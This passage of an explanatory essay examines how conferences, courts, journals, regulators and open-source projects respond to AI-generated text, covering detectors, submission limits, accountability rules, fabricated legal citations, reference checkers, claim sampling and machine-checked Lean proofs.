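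The rejections of the 22 papers in the third row are the hardest to defend. A paper that scored 60% was rejected, with no appeal, if its author had declared no AI use, but not if she had admitted to some. If the score was right, the author who declared none had made a false declaration, which is a good reason to reject her paper. But the score was the only evidence of that, and if Pangram was wrong, her paper was rejected because she told the truth. The rule also treated an author who left the declaration blank as if she had denied using AI.

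In the second row, an author could lose the chance to appeal because a co-author had broken the rule in a different paper. A co-author's record may make a violation more likely, but it doesn't show who wrote this text.

Authors who used a less familiar model may also have been more likely to avoid detection. The chairs tested Pangram on text from OpenAI's models, but going by Nakajima and Mizuno's figures, it would probably have missed text from Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

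Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, object to using detectors this way at all. A detector estimates whether a model wrote the words, but a conference needs to know whether somebody broke its rules. They imagine two reviewers at a conference that lets reviewers use AI only to correct their English. One writes the assessment himself and has a model fix the grammar, which is allowed. The other pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, then writes every word of the review unaided. The detector will flag the first review but not the second.

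They also complain that the accused can't argue with a score such as 0.87, because it doesn't show what they are supposed to have done. They want conferences to choose in advance how many rule-abiding authors they are willing to accuse, to gather evidence such as disclosures and edit histories, and to let people contest a finding. The audit trail that NeurIPS required for 123 submissions comes close to this, but the rejections could not be appealed. They also warn that even a good detector accuses more innocent people than guilty ones when violations are rare, but this matters less here because violations in this track were evidently common.

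The argument that reading takes more effort than writing also needs evidence that the chairs did not offer. It justifies skipping a group of papers if few of them are good, and NeurIPS gives no figures on how good the flagged papers were. To find out, the chairs could have sent reviewers 30 flagged papers and 30 others without saying which were flagged. They argue instead that delegating the writing of a paper brings the community no benefit. That is plausible for position papers, where readers want to know what the authors think, but much less so for a paper that reports a new drug or a proof.

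ICML, another large AI conference, relied on different evidence when it enforced a ban on AI use by reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports 795 AI-assisted reviews by 506 people who had explicitly agreed not to use AI. ICML used no general AI text detector, and a person checked every case before the conference acted. It rejected the 497 submissions whose authors had nominated one of these reviewers.

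### Limits that ignore who wrote the text

The STOC 2027 conference allows authors, reviewers and committee members to use AI, although authors must disclose substantive use. It instead limits each author to five submissions, ends anonymity, and requires authors to post each paper publicly on the preprint server arXiv before the deadline. The organisers hope people will be slower to submit rushed drafts under their own names. Public papers also let reviewers use AI without leaking confidential material.

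STOC also requires a video with every paper, in which an author explains it for 20 to 30 minutes. The organisers worry that AI lets people solve open problems without understanding them, and then give talks at which they can't answer basic questions. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video takes the author hours but takes none of the reviewer's time unless there is reason for doubt, which restores some of the old balance between the effort of writing and the effort of reading. It will be harder for some honest authors than for others, especially those who speak English clumsily.

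The worry about authors who can't explain their work has some support. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal TMLR, picked ten papers in August that were due for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk first. Authors turned up for seven of the papers, and for three of those they could not answer basic questions, such as ones about their own notation. All ten papers were rejected. Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so the result is weak evidence about submissions in general.

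STOC had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, up from about 800. The public list it posted in November has 1,665. If each paper had three readers and the 99 committee members did all the reading, each member would read about 50 papers. The limit on submissions per author may have kept the total from being even higher, but it doesn't restrict how many authors can submit.

ICLR limits newcomers more tightly. For 2027 anyone may appear on up to 20 papers, but only one of those may lack an author with enough of a record to review for the conference. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no such author. The chairs rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. By the formula, an hour spent reviewing this group yields less than half as many good papers as an hour spent on the others. Reviewing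 them may still be worthwhile, and ICLR says many were excellent. The organisers admit that the limit may lead established researchers to lend their names to papers they did not work on.

Preprint servers have fewer people to do the checking. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, depends on volunteer moderators. Its *Moderation Policy* (2025) requires a public researcher profile that matches the author's name, bans pseudonyms, and rejects papers that aren't minimally informative. For about three months from November 2025, the server rejected all papers about AI models, which its director, Philip Cohen, explains was to ease the pressure on moderators. That limit applied no matter who wrote the papers, so it must have kept out good ones by people who had never used a chatbot.

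SocArXiv's current rules do depend partly on who or what wrote a text. Under its *AI Policy* (March 2026), authors may use AI for translation, copy-editing, dictation and data analysis if they say so, but may not use generated text verbatim. Moderators use their own judgement rather than leaving the decision to a detector, and may put a doubtful paper on hold and "move on to those that look more human-generated". The policy also bars some papers regardless of who wrote them, such as literature reviews that contribute nothing and superficial papers that propose a grand framework. These rules are easier to defend, because a moderator can point to the fault in the paper and the author can respond. The policy lists many short sections with bullet points as a warning sign, but a rule against that format would catch many dull but honest writers.

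Chiang cites a website that tracks the AI policies of 221 large or widely used open-source projects. Only 24 of them ban AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accept AI help under conditions such as disclosure or human review. Since June, GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, has let maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. In October it added automatic exemptions for accounts that are old enough or have had enough changes accepted. Maintainers can also stop outsiders from reporting problems at all, which Chiang regrets because reporting problems is the main way for people who can't program to help.

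Whether the origin of code matters depends partly on whether AI-written code takes longer to check. Developers of a Haskell compiler argued about this in July over a draft policy, which stated that models make different mistakes from people, in code that looks much the same at first glance. Moritz Angermann wanted a source for that claim and thought the rules should focus on the intended outcome. Wolfgang (2026) replied on the project's mailing list that "the outcome cannot be separated from the behavior that led to it". If the claim is true, reviewers have reason to ask about origin, since it affects how long they need to check the code. Curl avoids most of that checking time for pull requests because no human looks at one until it has passed 200 automated tests.

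AI also lowers the value of a contribution, because maintainers can now prompt a model themselves. Lamb would rather do that than pass comments to a model through a stranger, and plans to give priority to people who use the software, since they know what is wrong with it. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that tldraw and Flue no longer accept pull requests from outsiders and have their own AI agents write the changes.

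None of these limits makes the accepted code trustworthy. Chiang points to two attacks that hid malicious code in software other people relied on, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm. In both, the malicious versions came from developer accounts the projects already trusted, so a cap on newcomers would not have stopped them.

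## Rules that make a named person answer for the text

When a contribution gets past reviewers and turns out to be wrong, someone has to deal with the damage. Many institutions therefore now let people draft with any tool, as long as a named person takes responsibility for the result. Medical journals, American courts and the European Union all have rules of this kind. The rules let people use AI openly, and nobody has to guess who wrote a sentence. But they work only if the named person checks the text, and a name doesn't prove that anyone did.

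### What answering for a text involves

Answering for a text means explaining its claims, correcting any that are wrong, and facing consequences for the errors. The consultant can do all three for her report on the idle scanner. In a licensed profession, the consequences can include suspension.

A model can do only some of this. If the manager asks it about the scanner, it will produce a reason, but it never saw the department. Unless somebody saved the original session, it also has no record of how the sentence came about. It can rewrite the paragraph, and with access to the hospital's email it could send the correction. But it has no fee to withhold or licence to suspend.

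The company behind the model could bear a penalty. OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, so readers know whom to hold responsible. But a company that sells a writing tool doesn't promise to answer for every report written with it and knows nothing about the scanner.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, makes answerability part of its definition of an author. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to meet four criteria:

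- They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to getting, analysing or interpreting the data.
- They drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
- They approved the final version.
- They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy.

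The "or" in the second criterion means that someone can be an author without writing any of the text. A doctor who ran a trial and had a model draft the paper can be its author if she reviewed the draft critically, but someone who only helped with the writing can't.

A model that analysed the data and wrote the draft arguably meets the first two ICMJE criteria for authorship, which cover contributing to the research and drafting the paper. It fails the last, which requires authors to be accountable for the work. ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics exclude chatbots from authorship for that reason, however good their analysis or prose.

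In January 2026, ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). One part, *Use of AI by Authors*, holds people responsible for any AI-assisted material they submit and warns that journals may treat undisclosed AI use as misconduct in some circumstances.

### What the laws require

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose the use of AI. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that, under the draft guidelines, spellchecking and grammar correction generally don't trigger the duty.

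The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give 2 August 2026 as the date the duty takes effect. Some AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet a separate requirement to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

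Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the final guidelines require substantive review, not just a quick glance, and that any material change an AI makes after sign-off cancels the exemption from labelling. If an editor approves an article about hospital waiting lists on Monday and a colleague has a model rewrite it for the website on Tuesday, the new version needs another review or a label.

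The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's transparency rules. Around 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Signatories who want to use the exemption must identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe how their review works. Media companies can rely on their existing procedures. But the code doesn't require anyone to record the review of each text, so a regulator who asks whether somebody read a particular article may be shown only a general policy.

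California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies the same idea to medicine. If a clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to a patient about the patient's health, the message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. These requirements don't apply to messages about appointments or bills, or to messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. Physicians checked the AI replies in Duke University's experiment with patient messages, so those replies would have needed no disclaimer under this law.

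In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule is much older than chatbots, and it applies to an invented case whether it came from ChatGPT, a junior colleague or the lawyer's own faulty memory.

| Rule | Who has the duty | The duty | What removes it |
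|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Publishers of AI text on matters of public interest | Label the text | Human review or editorial control, plus a person or company with editorial responsibility |
| California, AB 3030 | Clinics and doctors' offices that send AI-written messages about a patient's health | Add a disclaimer and say how to reach a human | Review by a licensed or certified provider |
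| US federal courts, Rule 11 | Whoever signs a filing | Make a reasonable inquiry into the law | Nothing |

In 2023 some American judges added their own requirements. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked what it drafted. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, considered a similar rule for all its cases but declined to adopt one. Some newer rules apply whether or not a filer used AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This is better than a rule specific to AI, because a judge who can't find a cited case has the same problem however it got into the brief.

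### Fabricated cases in court

The best-known failure of this system is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research the reply to the airline's motion to dismiss, and the filing cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Another, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had also made up.

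In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, he found bad faith in the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and in false and misleading statements to the court. He did not object to the use of AI itself.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with a few where the use of AI was only alleged. It had reached 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026 (Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The total leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, so it can't show how common fakes are. A barrister's tracker for the United Kingdom reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

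The database held 1,492 American decisions when Vaquill downloaded it in October. Lawyers were involved in 587 and people representing themselves in 885. Most entries don't identify the AI tool, but some name products sold to lawyers. *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33% in such products. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* describes an apology by Sullivan & Cromwell, a large firm and one of the best known in New York, for a filing with fabricated citations.

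How a lawyer explains the mistake can affect the penalty. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said a lesser penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they filed their correction. In a New York case, a lawyer said viruses and malware on his computer were to blame, and he had to pay $1,500.

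Corrections can also go wrong. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up, and the sums awarded came to $110,204, the largest total for an American lawyer in the database. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyers in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. Lawyers for an American campaign group produced a corrected brief that contained more fake cases, according to Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt.

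A citation supports a claim about the law, so a lawyer who learns that a cited case doesn't exist has to find out whether the claim is true. These lawyers treated the citation alone as the error. A reader who sees only the corrected brief can't tell that its argument has lost its support.

The penalties vary widely. In April the Alabama Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200 in costs, restricted the lawyer's filings and referred the matter to the state bar. In a case described in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, an appeals panel only reminded a lawyer to be careful, over the dissent of a judge who wanted sanctions. Of the 587 American cases with lawyers, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 led to a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000.

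Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated a trial court's order. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

### A reading list nobody had checked

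The summer reading list that the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed in May 2025 failed at an earlier stage. It credited ten invented books to real novelists such as Isabel Allende, and it reached the newspapers in a supplement licensed from King Features, part of the publisher Hearst. According to GMU CARE, both papers confirmed that the material broke their rules and had bypassed their newsrooms.

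Readers saw a newspaper's name on the supplement and could reasonably assume that its editors had checked the contents. Each company in the chain could assume that another had checked them, and no rule gave the job to anyone in particular.

The chief executive of the company that owns the *Sun-Times* eventually published an apology for the list, and the paper changed its policy. Licensed material must now state its source and be reviewed by the newsroom's editors, and it can't appear as the newsroom's own work. That makes those editors responsible for the text before publication, when they can still take out fake books.

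A European newspaper that printed the same list would not have qualified for the exemption under the EU's rule because, although it would have had editorial responsibility, no human had reviewed the text. If book recommendations count as a matter of public interest, which the guidelines define broadly enough to include some cultural developments, the list would have needed an AI label. The label might have made readers more cautious, but the list would still have recommended books that don't exist.

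### Signing without checking

The simplest objection to relying on a named person is that LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* even though he was answerable under a rule that every American litigator knows. Scientific papers show the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. They were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams. All of these papers had named authors, and journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of the errors.

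Fines alone may give lawyers only a weak reason to check. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes time worth $600, and one unchecked brief in ten contains a fake. About 27% of the American lawyers' cases in the database led to a payment. If courts caught every fake, fined at that rate and set every payment at the median of $3,000, skipping the check would cost an average of

0.1 × 0.27 × $3,000 = $81 per brief

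The $600 and the one in ten are invented, and the real average payment is higher than the median, since 69 of the 158 payments were $5,000 or more. But with these figures, fines alone would make checking worthwhile only if the average payment exceeded about $22,000. A suspension or a public order naming the lawyer is a much stronger deterrent. People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, and the courts mostly give them warnings.

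Other people sign without checking because they have no time. Suppose a regional newspaper makes one editor answerable for 40 AI-drafted items a day, and each takes 15 minutes to check. Checking them all would take ten hours, on top of the editor's other work. The editor will skim, as clinicians sometimes do with notes that an AI scribe has drafted. When a false item gets through, the newspaper can blame the editor, though the fault lies mainly with whoever set the workload.

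A rule can make the organisation answerable as well as the person who signs. The American Bar Association's guidance already requires managers at law firms to set clear policies on generative AI. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit punished the lawyers and also placed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The EU lets a company hold editorial responsibility. An employer could also limit how many texts one person signs in a day and let that person refuse to sign.

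Courts sometimes expect the opposing party to check citations too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 over invented citations in 2025. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* reports that the court refused to award the opposing party its legal fees because that party should have caught the fakes. The decision encourages lawyers to read what their opponents cite, but it leaves a client paying legal fees caused by someone else's carelessness.

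### Whether the penalties work

The number of cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. Xexéo observes that almost all the references a leading 2026 model produces are correct.

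The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions are added to the database late. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, so the database has since gained more than 200 older decisions. It will probably gain more from this summer and autumn. Courts also rule some time after a lawyer files, so this year's decisions partly reflect what lawyers did last year.

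If penalties explained the fall, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than cases involving people who represent themselves. But American lawyers' share of the decisions rose from 24% before 2026 (225 of 944) to about 29% between January and mid-October (361 of roughly 1,240). This is weak evidence, since judges may have become readier to write about lawyers' mistakes, but it fits Charlotin's explanation better than deterrence.

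Better models should make invented cases even rarer, but they may also make lawyers less careful about the errors that remain. A misdescribed real case is harder to catch than an invented one, because a search will find it, and someone has to read the decision to discover that the court held something else.

### The cost of admitting AI use

Several of these rules rely on disclosure as well as a named person. ICMJE wants authors to describe how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper. Disclosure should help readers decide how carefully to check, but that also gives authors a reason not to disclose their AI use.

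Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma*. Participants trusted people such as professors, managers and designers less when they disclosed using AI in their work. Students' trust in a professor, for example, fell by about 16% when the professor admitted using AI for grading. The drop in trust remained when Schilke and Reimann changed the wording of the disclosure or made disclosure compulsory. It was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear. Participants trusted AI users even less when someone else exposed them.

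The effect varies with the setting. In the Duke experiment, labelling a message as AI-written lowered patients' satisfaction by only about three percentage points, though patients can be satisfied with a message without trusting its sender.

A writer who cares only about other people's trust can treat disclosure as a gamble. If admitting AI use costs *D*, exposure costs *E* and the chance of exposure is *p*, it pays to admit it only if

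*p* × *E* > *D*

Suppose admitting AI use lowers readers' trust in a writer by 16 points and being exposed lowers it by 24. The writer then keeps more trust by admitting it only if the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. A good detector catches most text that a model wrote from scratch, so people who paste in whole essays have a reason to disclose. Someone who had a model smooth a few paragraphs or suggest the argument is much less likely to be exposed and does better by saying nothing. The disclosures that readers see may therefore come mostly from heavy users and unusually honest people, and readers will learn little from a missing disclosure.

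Institutions can change both *E* and *D*. ICMJE raises *E* by warning that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct. Courts lower *D* when they are more lenient with lawyers who admit using AI early. A journal could lower it further by showing the disclosure to the editor but withholding it from reviewers until they have judged the paper. The EU and California remove *D* for reviewed text by not requiring a label. This rewards publishers who review what they publish, but without a record of each review, it also rewards those who falsely claim to.

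Requiring less disclosure can also help. Xexéo cites David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who argue that disclosure should be compulsory only when the use of AI was intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. Researchers would then not have to risk readers' trust by disclosing that they used AI to correct punctuation.

Xexéo also wants authors to record how someone evaluated the text, separately from how it was produced. The consultant could write: "A model drafted this report from my dictation. I checked the scanner times against the department's log, but not the staffing figures." The manager would then know to check the staffing figures before hiring any porters.

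## Checking the content itself

Whoever answers for a text, or decides whether to rely on it, can check it at several depths. Suppose a briefing tells a hospital manager that evening appointments cut waits for scans by 18% in a 2023 trial, and recommends that her hospital offer them too. She could ask, from the easiest question to the hardest:

- Does the trial exist?
- Does its published report give the figure of 18%?
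- Does that figure follow from the trial's data?
- Does the recommendation follow from the figure, given that her hospital may have no staff for evenings?
- Did the briefing tell her anything worth her time?

She can settle whether the trial exists in about a minute. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a text was worth reading.

### Invented references

Because scholarly databases list most published research, a reference checker can search Crossref, Semantic Scholar and similar databases for the title, authors and year of each entry in a bibliography. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, built one called RefChecker, which searches the web for any entry it can't match. They counted a reference as invented only if the work didn't exist or the list of authors was badly wrong, and ignored slips such as a wrong year. Even so, roughly one in twenty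 of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at the security conference USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented. One scan cost about $0.04 per paper, so a conference could check 5,000 papers for about $200.

An audit has to allow for real works that are missing from databases. Yin measured how often titles had no match before language models were common, and counted only the excess over that rate as invented. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) report that the resulting estimates for 2025 range from 0.21% of references on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. They also describe an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Language models may not have produced all of these references,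 since some could come from businesses that sell fake papers.

A conference can enforce a rule against invented references without settling that question. The computational linguistics conference ACL screened the final versions of its accepted papers in 2026 and found more than 100 that cited non-existent works. Software flagged the references, and senior members of the committee confirmed each one. The chairs then rejected the papers and said it made no difference whether a person or a model had produced the reference. The authors have to resubmit in the usual way. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 such papers at ACL's conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

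EMNLP, a related conference, now screens papers before review. According to GPTZero, which supplies the software, the software checks every entry in every submitted bibliography, and senior committee members verify the entries it flags. The conference may reject a paper over a single unverifiable reference and bar all the paper's authors until after the 2027 meeting. Badalova and Mayr also cite a *Nature* news report that researchers who use invented references face a ban from the preprint server arXiv.

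People need to confirm the flags because the tools make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand, 33 of which had a problem.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |

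Most references are genuine, so wrong flags would far outnumber right ones. In 1,000 references at arXiv's estimated rate of 0.39%, about four are invented. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would flag those four and about 500 genuine ones. At a minute each, checking the flagged references would take a person more than eight hours, about half the time needed to look up all 1,000.

The real figure is probably better than that. The test used only three documents, and its "problem" references included ones with a wrong identifier or venue, which Russinovich and colleagues deliberately ignored. A different tool, described in *Hallucination Detector* (2026), flagged 94 of 100 invented references that had got through peer review at NeurIPS 2025, mostly because the listed authors had written no such paper. But that test included no genuine references, so it couldn't measure false positives.

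An institution can tolerate far more wrong flags from a reference checker than from an AI text detector. Anyone can search for a flagged reference, and an author who cited a real but obscure paper can settle the matter by sending a copy. A writer wrongly flagged by a detector has no equally conclusive reply. A careless institution could still do harm by rejecting papers solely because the reference checker flagged them.

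It is less clear what an invented reference shows about the rest of a paper. At least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 had one. The sarcastically titled blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) asks whether the conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. An invented reference is good evidence that none of the authors looked it up, so the claim it is cited for needs checking. The experiments may still be sound, but a reviewer has more reason to ask for the code.

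### Whether the source supports the claim

A real source may not support the claim a writer cites it for. In August, New York University Press withdrew *Designer Science*, a history of the intelligent design movement. Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* explains that the author, C.W. Howell, mistook a passage in a court ruling for a direct quotation from the scientist Michael Behe. The ruling and Behe are both real, so a reference checker would have found nothing wrong.

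To automate this check, a program splits a text into separate claims, finds the relevant source passage for each, and asks a language model whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The model has to detect small differences between the claim and the passage. For example, if the trial found that evening appointments shortened waits for urgent scans, that finding doesn't support a claim about scans in general.

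Clinical notes can be checked against the transcript of the consultation. In the audit by Fox and colleagues described earlier, AI models looked for errors, and a physician who reviewed a sample of 21 reported errors confirmed 20. Because the sample was so small, the share of all reported errors that are real could be as low as about 76%. The review also didn't cover errors that the models missed. A hospital could estimate how many are missed by planting known errors in some notes and counting how many the software catches.

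Few hospitals seem to publish this kind of evidence. Ekstrom found that none of six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes in everyday use had systematically compared how well AI and human notes preserved the patient's story. Ekstrom proposes an audit that follows the order in which a scribe works. It would first measure transcription errors by language, accent and dialect, then errors about who said what, then omissions from the note. A hospital could then see where the errors start. If the scribe mistranscribes patients with a particular accent, for example, a better summarising model won't fix those errors.

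Even a perfect comparison with the transcript can't verify everything in a note. If a note records "abdomen soft" and nobody said so aloud, the software can only flag that the finding isn't in the transcript. Only the doctor can tell whether they examined the patient in silence or the scribe invented the finding.

### Whether the numbers hold

Simple arithmetic exposes some false figures. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated a service in whole numbers from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.47. Their ratings would have to add up to 69.4, which is impossible. The nearest possible averages are 3.45 and 3.50. Psychologists call this the GRIM test. It catches only some errors, and none in samples of 100 or more, where every two-decimal average is possible.

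A stronger check is to rerun the analysis, which requires the original data and usually the code. This can show that a figure follows from the data, but the data may still be bad.

Other researchers often repeat a result without doing any of this. In May 2025 a journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT had "large positive" effects on students' performance. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that the publisher retracted it over doubts about whether its findings were reliable. By then, other papers had cited it hundreds of times. Anyone who checked those citations would have found a real paper that made the claim.

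### Checking some of the claims

Few readers have time to check everything, and small error rates add up. Suppose a report makes 20 factual claims, each with a 2% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

So a writer who gets 98% of claims right will still produce a report with an error about one time in three.

Now suppose that two of the 20 claims are false and a checker has time for five, chosen at random. The first has an 18 in 20 chance of being true. If it is true, the next has a 17 in 19 chance, and so on:

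P(all five are true) = 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 ≈ 55%

The checker therefore catches the report only 45% of the time. More checking helps, but slowly.

| Claims checked (of 20) | Chance of finding an error if 1 is false | If 2 are false | If 5 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 81% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 14 | 70% | 92% | over 99% |

Random checks are good at finding careless writers, even though they often miss a particular error. If a consultant submits ten such reports, each with two false claims, and the hospital checks five random claims in each, it has a 99.7% chance of catching at least one false claim. The hospital needs to know that the same person is responsible for all ten reports, but not whether a model drafted them.

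A checker can also do better than chance by starting with the claims on which a decision depends.

### Machine-checked proof

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written for a program such as Lean, so mathematicians don't have to check a sample. They call this a formal proof. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes a hypothetical mathematician who receives a proof in a letter from a stranger in India. It might be brilliant or nonsense, and she would need hours to find out. If the stranger had sent a formal proof, the program could check the logic, and she would have to understand only the terms in the statement of the theorem.

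The person or AI model that formalises a proof writes a statement of the theorem and a proof of it in Lean's language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Proofs can also cite results in a shared library called mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

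Formal proofs used to take too much work for most papers. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own papers.

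The kernel itself could have a fault. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false statement. But the kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that people can export a proof and check it with a separate program.

Lean checks a proof of exactly the statement in the code, so a person has to check that the statement matches the intended theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of Lean code that look like this theorem but are false, because they use Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the code as a properly written statement, but nobody could prove it.

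A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. For example, the code might state the conjecture only for numbers that are greater than 10 and less than 5. There are no such numbers, so the statement is true, and Lean will accept a short proof of it even if the conjecture is false.

Reading the statement can take a long time, because its meaning depends on the definitions behind it. The start-up Axiom used AI agents to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups (a group is a mathematical description of symmetry). The original proof took about a hundred mathematicians several decades. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the Lean version runs to 43.1 million lines. The work exposed a problem in one published argument, which they avoided by taking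 another route.

To understand what Axiom's agents proved, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of some of the groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the agents proved it. If a definition were wrong, the list would probably be wrong too, and the proof would have failed.

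Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code ran successfully on that machine.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other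 two took from that paper.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did, and Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign. But the withdrawals all came from a single mistake, so they are weak evidence about how many errors remain in the other papers without code.

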